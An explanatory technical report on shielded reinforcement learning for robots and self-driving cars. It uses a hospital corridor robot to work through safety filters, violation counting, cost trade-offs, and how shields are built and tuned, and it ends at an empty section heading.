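# Shielded reinforcement learning for robots and self-driving cars: safety during training and final task performance

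## What a shield does and which two goals it serves

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use it for robots and self-driving cars because it can find good behaviour in situations too complicated to program by hand. A crash in a simulator does no damage, but on a real machine it can wreck the hardware or hurt someone. A shield is a checker between the agent and its environment that lets through only the actions it classifies as safe. Control engineers build similar checkers called safety filters, and because they do the same job, this report calls both shields.

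### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry medicine down a narrow corridor that people also use. Twice a second the robot reads its state, which here means its position, its speed and the distance to the nearest person. It then takes an action: speed up, hold speed, or brake. Each half second costs it 1 point of reward, and a delivery earns 100. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and training consists of changing that rule. The return is the total reward that a policy collects, so a 30-second trip (60 steps) returns 40 points and a 40-second trip returns 20. Most algorithms discount rewards that lie further off, which makes the return

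R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Return is the usual measure of task performance.

The underlying model is a Markov decision process, which gives, for every state and action, the probability of each next state and the reward that comes with it. The agent starts without these probabilities and can only learn what an action leads to by taking it. It therefore has to divide its time between exploitation (taking the action that has worked best so far) and exploration (trying others in case one is better). A common method is to have the agent choose at random with some small probability. If that probability is one in ten, the robot makes about eight random choices in a 40-second trip, and two or three of them will be "speed up", even if someone is standing in the way. Early in training,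 the deliberate choices are hardly better, because the agent's estimate of the best action is still close to a guess. The designers can subtract 500 points for hitting someone, but the agent learns nothing from this penalty until the robot has hit someone, probably several times.

A violation occurs when the system enters a state that its designers have declared unacceptable. In the corridor, a violation is contact with a person while the robot is moving. If any contact counted, no robot could rule out violations, since people may walk into it while it stands still.

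The safe set contains the states from which some sequence of actions avoids every violation forever. It is smaller than the set of states in which no violation has occurred yet. Suppose a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second brakes at 1.2 metres per second squared, and a person may walk towards it at 1 metre per second. The robot needs one second and 0.6 metres to stop, and the person can cover another metre in that time, so the robot needs 1.6 metres of clear floor. With only 1.5 metres, it is already outside the safe set even though it has touched nobody, because no action can stop it in time if the person keeps walking.

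### One time step with a shield in the loop

Put a shield into the robot and follow a single half-second step. (Let speed increases take effect at once, to keep the sums short.)

1. The sensors give the state: the robot is moving at 1.2 metres per second and the nearest person is 3 metres ahead.
2. The policy picks "speed up", to 1.8 metres per second.
3. The shield runs that action forward in its own model. In half a second the robot would cover 0.9 metres and the person up to 0.5, which leaves 1.6. Stopping from the higher speed takes a second and a half and uses up as much as 2.85 metres between the two of them. The action leads out of the safe set.
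4. The shield refuses it and sends "hold speed" to the motors, since holding leaves 1.9 metres and the robot needs only 1.6. This is one intervention. A simpler shield would hand over to a fallback controller, a plain trusted routine that here brakes to a stop.
5. The robot moves, the person moves or stays put, and the agent receives the next state and its reward of −1.
6. The learning algorithm uses that experience to adjust the policy.

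The shield stopped the robot from speeding up because its model includes the worst case, in which the person 3 metres away walks straight towards the robot. Most people don't do that. This person may well have been walking away, in which case speeding up would have been harmless and saved time. A shield is strict if it blocks many actions, including some harmless ones, and permissive if it blocks only those it must.

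When worst-case assumptions would forbid nearly every action, designers can instead set a risk threshold, and the shield blocks any action whose probability of leading to a violation is above it. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate this probability by assuming that the agent takes the action once and then behaves as safely as possible. If every available action exceeds the threshold, one of their two kinds of shield permits the least risky ones so that the agent can always act.

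### The 2017 proposal

Computer scientists had already proposed shields for enforcing safety rules on running systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied them to a learning agent. The designer supplies a set of safety rules and a coarse model of how the environment can behave. The rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this never happens" or "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". An algorithm then treats the problem as a game between the system and the environment, in which the environment wins if a rule is broken. It finds the states from which the system can always prevent a violation. These states, called the "winning region" of the game, are the safe set.

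A shield has to calculate ahead because the last chance to prevent damage usually comes well before the damage itself. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. Their other example is a 100-litre water tank whose inflow can reach 2 litres per second and whose valve, once opened, has to stay open for at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, although a tank at 94 litres is in no immediate danger of overflowing.

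A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In preemptive shielding, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. The corridor robot's policy would receive "hold speed" and "brake" and pick one of them. In post-posed shielding, it checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe, as in the six steps above. Recent papers mostly use the terms pre-shield and post-shield. A pre-shield leaves the final choice to the policy but requires a learning algorithm that can take a list of permitted actions as input. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns, but its corrections can distort what the agent learns from.

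Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, given the designer's model of the environment. The shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with that model. A coarse model is consistent with many environments, most of them more dangerous than the real one, so the shield can block actions that are safe in practice. They also argue that a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes will converge under a shield, because the shield and environment together form another such process. This argument requires that the shield correct actions by a fixed rule and that the learner can observe any internal state of the shield that matters. The algorithm then converges to the best policy for the shielded environment. Whether that is also the best safe policy in the real environment depends on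 how much the shield forbids.

In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block in a scene of 480 by 480 pixels, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. Building the shield took two seconds. The unshielded car earned more reward as it learned but was still crashing into walls at the end of the run. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed. Across four test problems, including a robot in a grid world and an Atari game, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. These problems are small, and the learning curves were recorded with the shield in place, so they don't show how the policies would perform without it. Alshiekh and colleagues say that a post-posed shield has to stay active after learning. They also say the main drawback of shielding is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe,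 which they think is unavoidable.

The term has since broadened. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "shield" for any runtime module that modifies or rejects unsafe actions, whether its designers built it from a formal analysis or from experience. Two systems called shields can therefore offer very different guarantees.

### Safety while learning and quality afterwards

Safe reinforcement learning can have either of two goals, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. The first is for the machine to do no damage while it learns, which people can check by counting violations during training. The second is a final policy that earns a high return and acts safely when it is in use.

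*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an overview by researchers who developed the method, describes a demonstration in which a shield made training safer but barely changed final performance. An agent steered a delivery drone through a simulated grid while a second drone moved about in it. Without a shield, the agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded agent did. But the shielded agent had no collisions while learning and needed only a fraction of the training time.

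An agent's return can also hide persistent safety violations. Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent to cross slippery ground beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. Without a shield, the agent settled at a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. With these rewards, an agent that reached the goal in 95 of 100 runs and fell in during the other five would still average 0.90 out of a possible 1.

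In the opposite case, training goes safely but the policy can't be trusted without the shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happens. An unshielded agent learns that an action is bad from the negative reward that follows. If the shield blocks the action every time, the agent never receives that reward and may rate the action as highly as any other. The corridor robot could finish training without a collision and still have a policy that picks "speed up" with a nurse 2 metres ahead, because picking it never led to a negative reward.

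Researchers disagree about whether protecting an agent during training must reduce its final performance. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), the common understanding is that hard safety constraints during training interfere with learning and limit what the final policy can achieve. The same paper claims to prove that they need not, provided the agent trains and later runs behind the same safety filter. Much of this result depends on keeping the filter after training, and a single score for "the shielded agent" gives no way to examine that condition.

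The four-way test runs two policies, one trained with a shield and one trained without, each with the shield on and with the shield off.

| | Shield on during the test | Shield off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with a shield** | The system as most builders of shields intend to run it | What the policy does with its protection gone |
| **Trained without a shield** | A shield added to a policy that has never met one | Ordinary reinforcement learning |

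Each cell needs both a return and a count of violations, and the runs should use the same shield and starting conditions. Comparing the cells in the left-hand column shows whether shielded training hurt performance for a machine that will keep its shield. Comparing those in the top row shows how much the policy depends on the shield. Könighofer and colleagues ran such a comparison on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, with 1,000 games for each policy with the shield and 1,000 without. The policies scored similarly with the shield on but differently with it off. All four cells describe finished policies, so the count of violations during training has to come from the training log.

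### Penalties and constrained learning

The two main alternatives to shielding are reward penalties and constrained learning. A reward penalty, such as the corridor robot's 500 points for hitting someone, discourages violations. Constrained learning leaves the reward unchanged and maximises return while keeping the expected total cost of violations under a limit. Both can eventually produce a careful policy, but neither blocks actions during training, so the agent learns what is dangerous largely by doing it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) point out in *Safety Filtering While Training* that constrained methods may need to break the constraints to learn a safe policy, which makes them unsuitable for training directly on physical machines.

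In their drone simulation, 82.8 per cent of training steps broke a constraint when there was no penalty and no filter. The most effective penalty they tried reduced that to 67.0 per cent. Training with a safety filter, a penalty for needing correction and safe starting positions reduced it to about 0.2 per cent, which they attribute to having softened the constraints slightly. These figures count constraint violations, not crashes. The permitted region was 5 per cent smaller than the path the drone had to follow, so even good tracking produced violations. Still, a penalty that lets two steps in three break a constraint gives no protection during training. There is no matching figure for constrained learning because the constrained method they tried failed to converge on the task.

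A shield can be combined with either alternative, but unlike them it requires a usable model of danger before training starts. Whoever trains the corridor robot has to make several decisions, roughly in this order. They first judge how much harm unsafe exploration could do, since a bump on a ward matters more than a bump in a simulator, and use that to decide whether a shield is worth building. If it is, they build one, choose how strict to make it, and estimate how much final performance it is likely to take away. They then connect it to the learning algorithm and deal with training that stalls or jitters. Once the policy is finished, they decide whether to keep the shield on. Experience with cars and robots is relevant to all these choices. The last step is to test the policy and the shield, both together and separately.

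## Pricing unsafe exploration

Whether training has to be safe depends first on where it takes place. A crash in simulation uses only a little computing time. If a robot hits a nurse on a real ward, the nurse may be hurt, and someone has to inspect the robot, perhaps repair it, and return it to its starting point. A team that can do all its training in simulation can therefore allow any number of crashes, and may want a shield only for the finished product. A team that trains on hardware has to work out what a crash costs and which crashes it will not accept at all.

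### Simulation or hardware

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, relies heavily on simulation. When it announced a new simulator in February, Waymo (2026) said that its driving software covers billions of virtual miles and masters complex scenarios long before it meets them on public roads. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists reinforcement learning as part of the training, along with very large-scale "closed-loop" simulation. In an August post, Waymo (2026) explained that the loop has to be closed because recorded traffic moves as it did on the day of the recording, whatever the simulated car does, so an agent that swerves learns nothing about how other drivers would respond. In a closed-loop simulation, the other cars do respond, and the agent can learn from the consequences of its actions.

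This only works if the simulator is good. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waabi, another self-driving company, gives its simulator a "realism score" of 99.7 per cent, a measure of how closely a robotaxi's driving on real roads matches its driving in simulation. Waabi devised the test itself, and its competitors don't share comparable figures. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, thinks developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators use simulated tests to decide whether a car is safe.

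Even a small error in a simulator can matter a great deal, because a learning agent searches for whatever earns reward and may find the error. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a robot built for reinforcement learning research, reports an early experiment in which the agent found a behaviour that scored highly in simulation but that the physical robot could not reproduce. Training on the physical robot avoids this problem, but then the random actions of exploration must not break it.

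Some robots have little need for a shield. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that plays Atari games by moving a real controller in front of a screen. The system can only move a joystick, costs less than 1,000 dollars, and ran reinforcement learning experiments for weeks without a mechanical failure.

Larger robots need a good deal of human help. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms at Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The arms learned first from human demonstrations and then practised the real tasks, staying fairly close to what they could already do. Each round of box practice consisted of 600 trials in which the robots worked alone and 360 in which expert operators stepped in to correct them. If every trial ran to its ten-minute limit, a round would take 160 robot-hours.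 After two rounds, the robots assembled about twice as many boxes an hour. People also judged whether each trial had succeeded and reset the scene, and technicians maintained and repaired the robots. The operators did part of a shield's job, though Amin and colleagues note that even experts don't intervene with consistent quality.

Some training on hardware is much shorter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a system that learned assembly and cable routing in 25 to 50 minutes, and a four-legged robot that learned to stand and walk in an hour. The survey still concludes that safe exploration requires human oversight and physical safeguards. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) notes that supervision also limits how much a robot can practise, because people get tired, react late and cost money. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) uses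 a second robot for part of the supervision. The second robot protects a small humanoid while it learns, detects its failures and resets it, but can't yet carry a full-sized humanoid. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that its algorithm reduced falls during training, though only in simulation, and says that complete safety still requires emergency stops, human supervision and formal validation.

Physical precautions are sometimes cheaper than a shield. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory arm that flails at random when it starts to learn. The factory can put a barrier around the arm or switch it off whenever someone comes near. These precautions would help the corridor robot only in early training, because its job is to move among people.

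Ray, Achiam and Amodei predicted in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that training would move from simulators to the real world because human behaviour is hard to simulate. That has happened for some robot arms. Waymo, whose cars have to deal with human behaviour, has instead built better simulators.

### What an attempt costs

Damage is only part of the cost of exploring on hardware. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, kept a ledger for a small home-built arm that moved a cube into a tray and back again. For every attempt they recorded the time t, the joint travel d (the total angle through which the joints turned, a stand-in for wear) and the number of human interventions h. The price of an attempt is then

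λ₁t + λ₂d + λ₃h

where the three weights are what the operator thinks a second of robot time, a degree of joint travel and an interruption are worth.

In the first ten-minute session, five of the eleven attempts failed. These failures took up 242 of the 434 seconds the arm spent carrying out its policies, or 56 per cent. In five later sessions, the share fell to 27 per cent under a simple rule that kept retrying and 36 per cent under a rule that called for help after two failures in a row, though with so few sessions the difference between the rules could be chance. About another quarter of the robot's time went on returning to its starting pose and waiting for the camera to check the result. One hobby arm is a very small sample, and its policies weren't learning during these sessions. A robot that is still learning would presumably fail more often.

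Human time is also easy to attribute to the wrong cause. In the ledger, the rule that called for help used 10.4 seconds of human time per success, against 2.3 seconds for the simple rule. Most of this had nothing to do with the rule. Cubes knocked out of reach accounted for 7.1 seconds, and stops needed only because of the rule accounted for 0.8. The price of a violation should likewise include downtime and the supervisor's attention only to the extent that the violation caused them.

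### Penalties and budgets

To compare two ways of training, a team also has to decide how to add violations up. Let cₜ be 1 if a violation occurs at step t and 0 if not. With a reward penalty of p, the agent maximises

E[Σ (rₜ − p·cₜ)]

where Σ adds up the steps of a run and E takes the average over many runs.

With a fixed penalty, the designer can't tell in advance how many violations the best policy will commit. Suppose the corridor robot can save ten seconds a trip by rushing, which is worth 20 points, but then hits someone on one trip in 50. A 500-point penalty averages out to 10 points a trip, less than the 20 gained, so the best policy is to rush. A penalty above 1,000 points would change that, but the designer can calculate the threshold only by knowing the collision rate beforehand. Ray and colleagues note more generally that nobody can check before training whether a given penalty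 matches the safety they want. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing; the corridor robot, for example, might stay at its charging point.

A penalty can also be the same for very different failures. Amin and colleagues subtract 1 for every step and a large constant when a trial fails. A robot making espresso loses the same constant whether it runs out of time or drops the heavy metal handle that holds the coffee.

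Constrained learning asks the designer for an acceptable outcome instead. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more cost functions to the ordinary kind and gives each a budget. With a single cost and a budget d, the agent has to

maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d.

OpenAI illustrates the difference between ordinary and constrained reinforcement learning with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine, and the car may do best by driving recklessly if trips pay well enough. Constrained reinforcement learning instead has the designer set an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate. Ray and colleagues add that a cost function such as "do not strike a human" can carry over from one task to another,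 whereas a reward for assembling one product helps little with the next.

The budget limits only the average cost. A budget of 0.001 collisions per delivery allows 100 collisions over 100,000 deliveries. A budget of one dollar per delivery allows either a one-dollar scuff on every delivery or a single 100,000-dollar accident in 100,000 deliveries. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example with a budget of 0.5, where the best policy that satisfies the budget takes the costly action half the time. Every run that includes this action exceeds 0.5, but the average is exactly 0.5, so the policy counts as safe.

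Designers can tighten the condition by limiting the probability that a run's total cost exceeds some figure, or by limiting the average cost of the worst few per cent of runs. Both conditions put more weight on unusually bad runs but still allow some catastrophes.

A constrained learner can still do damage while it learns to meet its budget, so the method suits some training settings better than others. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) see a lot of promise in such "soft" constraints where unsafe actions cause no major damage. A simulator fits that description, and a small robot in a padded room might too.

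### Counting over the whole of training

To measure the harm done by exploration, a team has to count from the first training step. The obvious measure is the cumulative number of violations over all N steps:

V = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N

The total number of violations, V, is the right figure for calculating a repair bill. It is awkward for comparing training runs of different lengths, since 200 violations in an afternoon is a much higher rate than 200 in a year. Dividing V by the number of steps, N, gives the cost rate, ρ = V/N.

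Ray and colleagues made the cost rate one of three measures in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding obstacles and danger zones. The other two are the average return and the average cost per episode, which describe how well the final policy performs and how safe it is. They concede that the choice is debatable. A long training run can hide a bad start. If 200 violations occur in the first million steps, the cost rate is 0.0002, but nine million more steps without a violation lower it to 0.00002, even though the total is still 200. A training run in which safety varies widely can also have the same cost rate as a steady one.

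Their results still show why the measure is needed. They trained a standard algorithm, PPO, with and without a safety budget, using a penalty that adjusts itself to meet the budget. At the end of training, the constrained version exceeded the budget by only 2.6 per cent as much as the unconstrained version did, averaged over 18 environments. But its cost rate over the whole of training was 24.5 per cent of the unconstrained version's. Some of that cost was within the budget, but in a real building all of it would have been damage. The constrained version's final return was also only 24 per cent of the unconstrained version's. A team that looked only at the finished policies would notice the lost return but miss most of the harm done during training.

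### Zero as a rule

The strictest approach drops the averages. If F is the set of failure states, a policy is acceptable only if

Pr[sₜ is not in F, for every t] = 1

so the probability of ever failing has to be exactly zero. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* calls this "categorical" avoidance of failure and describes it as the limiting case of a constrained process, with a budget of zero or an infinite cost for each violation. A one-in-a-million crash breaks the rule just as a daily one does. Krasowski and colleagues think guarantees this hard are necessary wherever failures are disastrous, and they name autonomous driving and work alongside people as examples.

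A guarantee of zero violations applies only to a particular list of failures and a particular model of the world. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that designers often weaken the requirement to "legal" or "passive" safety, which excludes collisions that other people cause and the machine can't avoid. The corridor robot's definition of a violation also excludes these collisions. If the model assumes that nobody moves faster than 1 metre per second, the guarantee doesn't cover a running child. Counting trips without a violation can't confirm that the risk is zero, because any number of them is compatible with a small risk.

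The rule is no help, either, in choosing between two machines that both satisfy it. A robot that never leaves its charging point passes.

### A break-even calculation

Where a violation damages only equipment, a team can compare the shield's cost with the repairs it saves. Suppose (the figures are invented) that training the corridor robot without a shield would cause 200 violations, mostly collisions with walls and trolleys, and that training with a shield would cause 2. The shield costs 50,000 dollars to build. It also makes the finished robot slightly slower, which loses 0.50 dollars on each of 100,000 later deliveries. Assume that both finished robots cause equally many violations in use, so that these cancel out. The shield pays for itself if a violation costs more than

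(50,000 + 0.50 × 100,000) / (200 − 2) = 100,000 / 198 ≈ 505 dollars.

If a typical collision scuffs a panel and takes ten minutes of a technician's time, costing, say, $60, the shield saves about $12,000 and costs $100,000. If a typical collision wrecks a $3,000 sensor, the shield saves $594,000. In a simulator, a violation costs a fraction of a cent, so no shield could pay for itself by preventing crashes, although it might by shortening training.

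The break-even price increases with the number of deliveries if everything else stays the same. With a million deliveries, the lost performance comes to 500,000 dollars and the break-even price rises to about 2,778 dollars per violation. With no deliveries after training, as in a research project that ends when training does, it falls to about 253 dollars. The company pays to build the shield once but pays for lost performance on every delivery, so for a large fleet it may be worth spending much more on a shield that reduces performance less. At a million deliveries, cutting the loss from 50 cents to 25 cents per delivery saves 250,000 dollars, five times what the first shield cost to build.

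A team could also enter injuries as violations in this calculation. Suppose the robot hits a person in each of the 200 violations, and the average injury is valued at 2,000 dollars. The shield is then worth building at 100,000 deliveries but not at a million, where the calculation favors letting the robot hit another 198 people to earn half a dollar more on each later delivery. The hospital would receive that money, while the people injured would be patients and nurses. It would also be strange to accept more injuries in training simply because the product was expected to sell well.

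Teams usually discard every option that could injure someone, then compare the prices of the rest. Ray and colleagues likewise write that robots working with people should never injure them while exploring. For the corridor robot, this rules out unshielded training on an occupied ward, however much it would save. The team can still compare shielded training on the ward with practice in an empty corridor or in simulation.

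A limit of this kind is equivalent to an infinite penalty for breaking it, so the robot must keep to it however much performance it loses. That seems right for preventing a broken hip, but it would be absurd for preventing a scratched skirting board. A team that forbids every possible contact will end up with a very slow robot. The sensible course is to forbid only a short list of outcomes and assign finite penalties to the rest.

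### Where the sum goes wrong

The 505 dollars look precise, but they depend on the counts, and counts of violations tend to go wrong in a few predictable ways.

Violation counts leave out near misses. By default, Safety Gym counts an unsafe interaction as 1 and a near miss as 0, so a robot that stops two centimetres from an obstacle scores the same as one that never went near it. Suppose the shielded corridor robot had 2 violations but passed within a hand's breadth of people 300 times. The violation count would be a poor guide to what will happen in the next training run, and it is too small to give a reliable rate. A shield can help because a team can log its interventions, and can also run the same shield over the unshielded robot's data without letting it block anything, although a strict shield will overstate the danger.

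Ignoring the severity of violations is worse. In Safety Gym's standard tasks, the cost signal is 1 whether the robot knocks a vase, enters a danger zone, hits a moving object, or does all three in the same step. Suppose that 188 of the 200 unshielded violations cost 50 dollars each and the other 12 cost 8,000. The total is 105,400 dollars and the average is 527, slightly above the break-even price, so the shield seems worth building if the two violations that remain under it are average ones. They may well be worse than average, because a shield fails where its model of the world is wrong, and those may be the situations that nobody prepared for. If both remaining violations cost 8,000 dollars, the shield saves 89,400 dollars and costs 100,000. The team should add up the costs of the violations it expects to prevent, rather than multiply their number by an average.

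Finally, building the shield may have caused violations before training began. Some designers derive a shield from a known model of the machine, including its braking distance and top speed, which causes no violations. Others have the machine learn what is dangerous from experience, including failures. In the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent learns to estimate future costs while it trains, and their guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. If the corridor robot needed 150 violations to learn its shield, shielded training prevents a net 48 violations instead of 198, and the break-even price rises from 505 dollars to about 2,083 dollars.

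## Building the shield and choosing how strict it is

For every action the policy proposes, a shield must check whether the machine could still avoid a violation afterwards. There are several ways to compute this, which differ in what the designer must know beforehand and how complicated a machine they can handle. Each also depends on numbers the designer picks, such as the acceptable risk or the assumed braking force, and these largely determine how much the shield restricts the policy.

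### Model checking

Model checking suits problems that the designer can describe with a finite list of states. As in the 2017 proposal, the designer supplies a model of what each action can lead to and a rule in temporal logic, such as G ¬collision, which means "at every step, no collision". Software marks the states that break the rule. Call this set U. The algorithm then works backwards from it:

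D₀ = U

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ plus every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can force the next state into Dᵢ

When a round adds no new states to D, the states outside D are the safe set, and the shield permits any action that is certain to keep the agent there. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone next to a building in gusty wind. The drone can fly north or east, but the wind can push it into the building either way, so the first round adds its current position to D.

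If the model contains probabilities, the algorithm calculates risks instead. Let xₕ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within h steps, starting from state s. It is 1 if s is already unsafe, and x₀(s) is 0 for every other state. For longer horizons,

xₕ(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′. The sum is the risk of action a, which the shield compares with its threshold. Designers usually limit the horizon h, perhaps to the length of a mission or the life of a battery. If a sensor has a tiny chance of failing at every step, it will fail eventually, and with an infinite horizon every action would look equally dangerous.

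The computing time is proportional to the number of states, and each feature added to the model multiplies that number. If the corridor robot distinguishes 100 positions of its own, 10 speeds and 100 positions of a person, the model has 100,000 states. A second person raises the total to 10 million and a third to a billion. Designers therefore leave out features that don't affect safety, such as the robot's destination. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. The tool that Pranger and Könighofer published in 2026 lists every state individually, so it only works for small models.

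### Control barrier functions

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a list of states is only an approximation for a robot or a car. A control barrier function is a formula h(s) for the safety margin that remains in state s. (This h has nothing to do with the horizon.) The margin is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. The shield limits how fast it may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h(s)

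Here α is a positive constant. A machine with a large margin may use it up quickly, but one with no margin left may not go any further. If the policy proposes an action that violates the inequality, the shield carries out the nearest action that satisfies it.

For the corridor robot, the margin is the clear floor it has minus the clear floor it needs. If the gap to the person is d, the robot's speed is v, its braking is b and the person approaches at up to u, then

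h = d − v²/(2b) − u·v/b

With the earlier figures (1.2 metres per second, braking at 1.2 metres per second squared, a person approaching at 1 metre per second), this gives h = d − 1.6. If the robot can set its acceleration freely, the inequality allows at most

b · (α·h/(v + u) − 1)

When the person is 3 metres away and α is 1 per second, the robot must slow down at a rate of at least 0.44 metres per second squared. If α is 2 per second, it can speed up at a rate of up to 0.33 metres per second squared. At 1.6 metres, the robot must brake fully with either value. α changes how early the robot starts to slow down, but not which states count as safe.

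Finding the nearest permitted action is usually a small calculation that a robot can repeat hundreds of times a second. Finding h is harder. The designer needs the machine's equations of motion and a formula that leaves at least one permitted action within the motors' limits in every safe state. For a robot that can simply stop, the designer can derive the formula from the stopping distance. A two-legged robot may fall over if it stops abruptly, so it has no equally simple formula. Several barrier functions can also conflict, for example if the only way to avoid a person is to hit a trolley.

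### Predictive filters

A predictive filter doesn't need a formula for the safe set, because it looks for an escape route at every step. The designer provides a model f of how the machine moves and a set of safe end states, such as standing still. When the policy proposes action a, the filter looks for a sequence of N actions u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁ that

minimises |u₀ − a|² subject to sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, uᵢ), no violation on the way, and s_N in the safe end set.

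The filter allows action a if an escape route can begin with it. Otherwise, the filter carries out the action closest to a that can begin one. It searches again at the next step, and if it finds no escape route, the machine can follow the rest of the previous one, which still works if the model is correct.

Könighofer and colleagues describe a simpler related method called model predictive shielding, which checks only whether a known safe policy could bring the machine to a safe state within k steps. Checking one policy is faster than searching for a safe route, but it makes the shield stricter. If the safe policy can only brake in a straight line, the shield will block any action after which braking would not keep the car safe, even if the car could still escape by swerving.

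The search takes longer when the machine has more joints, the filter looks further ahead, or obstacles move. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, tested prediction on grids of 36 and 49 cells. They calculate that an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid. A shield that had to avoid all 25 would leave the agent little room.

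Prediction can also help a shield choose between safe actions. Jin and colleagues trained an agent on one grid and then put new obstacles in its path. A basic shield, which replaced every unsafe action with "stop", prevented crashes but left the agent standing in front of the obstacle forever. Their predictive shield found a way round by looking one step ahead. Looking two steps ahead gave slightly shorter routes but raised the computing time from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step. A supplied safety controller guaranteed that the agent wouldn't crash however far ahead the shield looked, so the extra prediction improved only the route.

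### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates the safe set of a continuous machine and takes disturbances such as wind into account. Let l(s) be the present safety margin, for example the distance between a drone and the nearest wall, with negative values for a collision. Let V(s) be the smallest margin that will ever occur if the drone acts as well as possible and the disturbance w is always as harmful as it can be. Then

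V(s) = min( l(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) )

The safe set consists of the states where V is at least zero. The shield permits an action if V stays at or above zero after the worst disturbance.

Exact methods compute V at the points of a grid. (They are usually called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, after the continuous-time version of the equation.) With 100 points per dimension, a machine whose state has three dimensions needs a million grid points, and one with six needs a trillion. A robot arm with six joints has twelve dimensions, since each joint has an angle and a speed, so exact computation is infeasible.

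A neural network can learn to approximate V from simulated experience, without a grid. This makes the method usable for much more complicated machines, but it loses the safety guarantee. If the network estimates a margin of 5 centimetres where the true value is minus 5, the shield will let the drone hit the wall. Designers can require an estimated margin of, say, 20 centimetres, which protects against errors smaller than that.

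Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also use a learned estimate in PROSH, but of expected future cost rather than of the worst case. Their agent carries a budget x for the cost it may still incur. Suppose the policy's proposal has an expected cost t above this budget, while the action that looks safest has an expected cost q below it. The shield then substitutes the safest action at random, with probability

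λ = (t − x) / (t − q)

if one ignores discounting. With t = 0.8, q = 0.2 and x = 0.5, it steps in half the time, and the average cost comes to exactly 0.5 if the estimates are right. PROSH needs no model of the environment.

### Choosing a risk threshold

A shield that works with probabilities needs a threshold, and the designer can make it absolute or relative. With an absolute threshold of 0.01, the shield permits every action whose risk is at most 1 per cent. The relative threshold of Könighofer and colleagues compares each action with the safest one available:

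δ · risk(s, a) ≤ lowest risk available in s

where δ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the safest action has a risk of 0.02. With δ = 0.5, the shield also permits actions with a risk of up to 0.04, and with δ = 1 it permits only the safest. A relative threshold always leaves at least one action. An absolute threshold of 0.01 would forbid everything in this situation, so the shield would have to permit the least risky action anyway.

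If some action carries no risk, however, the right-hand side of the relative rule is zero, and the shield blocks every action with any risk, no matter how small δ is. A robot that can always stand still safely would get no benefit from the more permissive setting.

Both rules assume that the agent will behave as safely as possible after the action. Könighofer and colleagues mention a stricter alternative in which the shield assumes the most dangerous later behaviour and blocks any action that could lead to it. A learning agent may well behave poorly later, so the optimistic assumption can let through several risky actions in a row.

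Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with absolute thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on their slippery ground beside lava, where the agent had a 10% chance of slipping in the direction of the slope. The shield in effect set a minimum distance from the lava. Averaged over five training runs, the agents' reward was high early in training with both thresholds, and they fell only a few times. A stricter threshold presumably reduces performance little where the agent has room to keep its distance, but it might stop a robot altogether in a corridor barely wider than the robot.

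### What the threshold guarantees over a whole run

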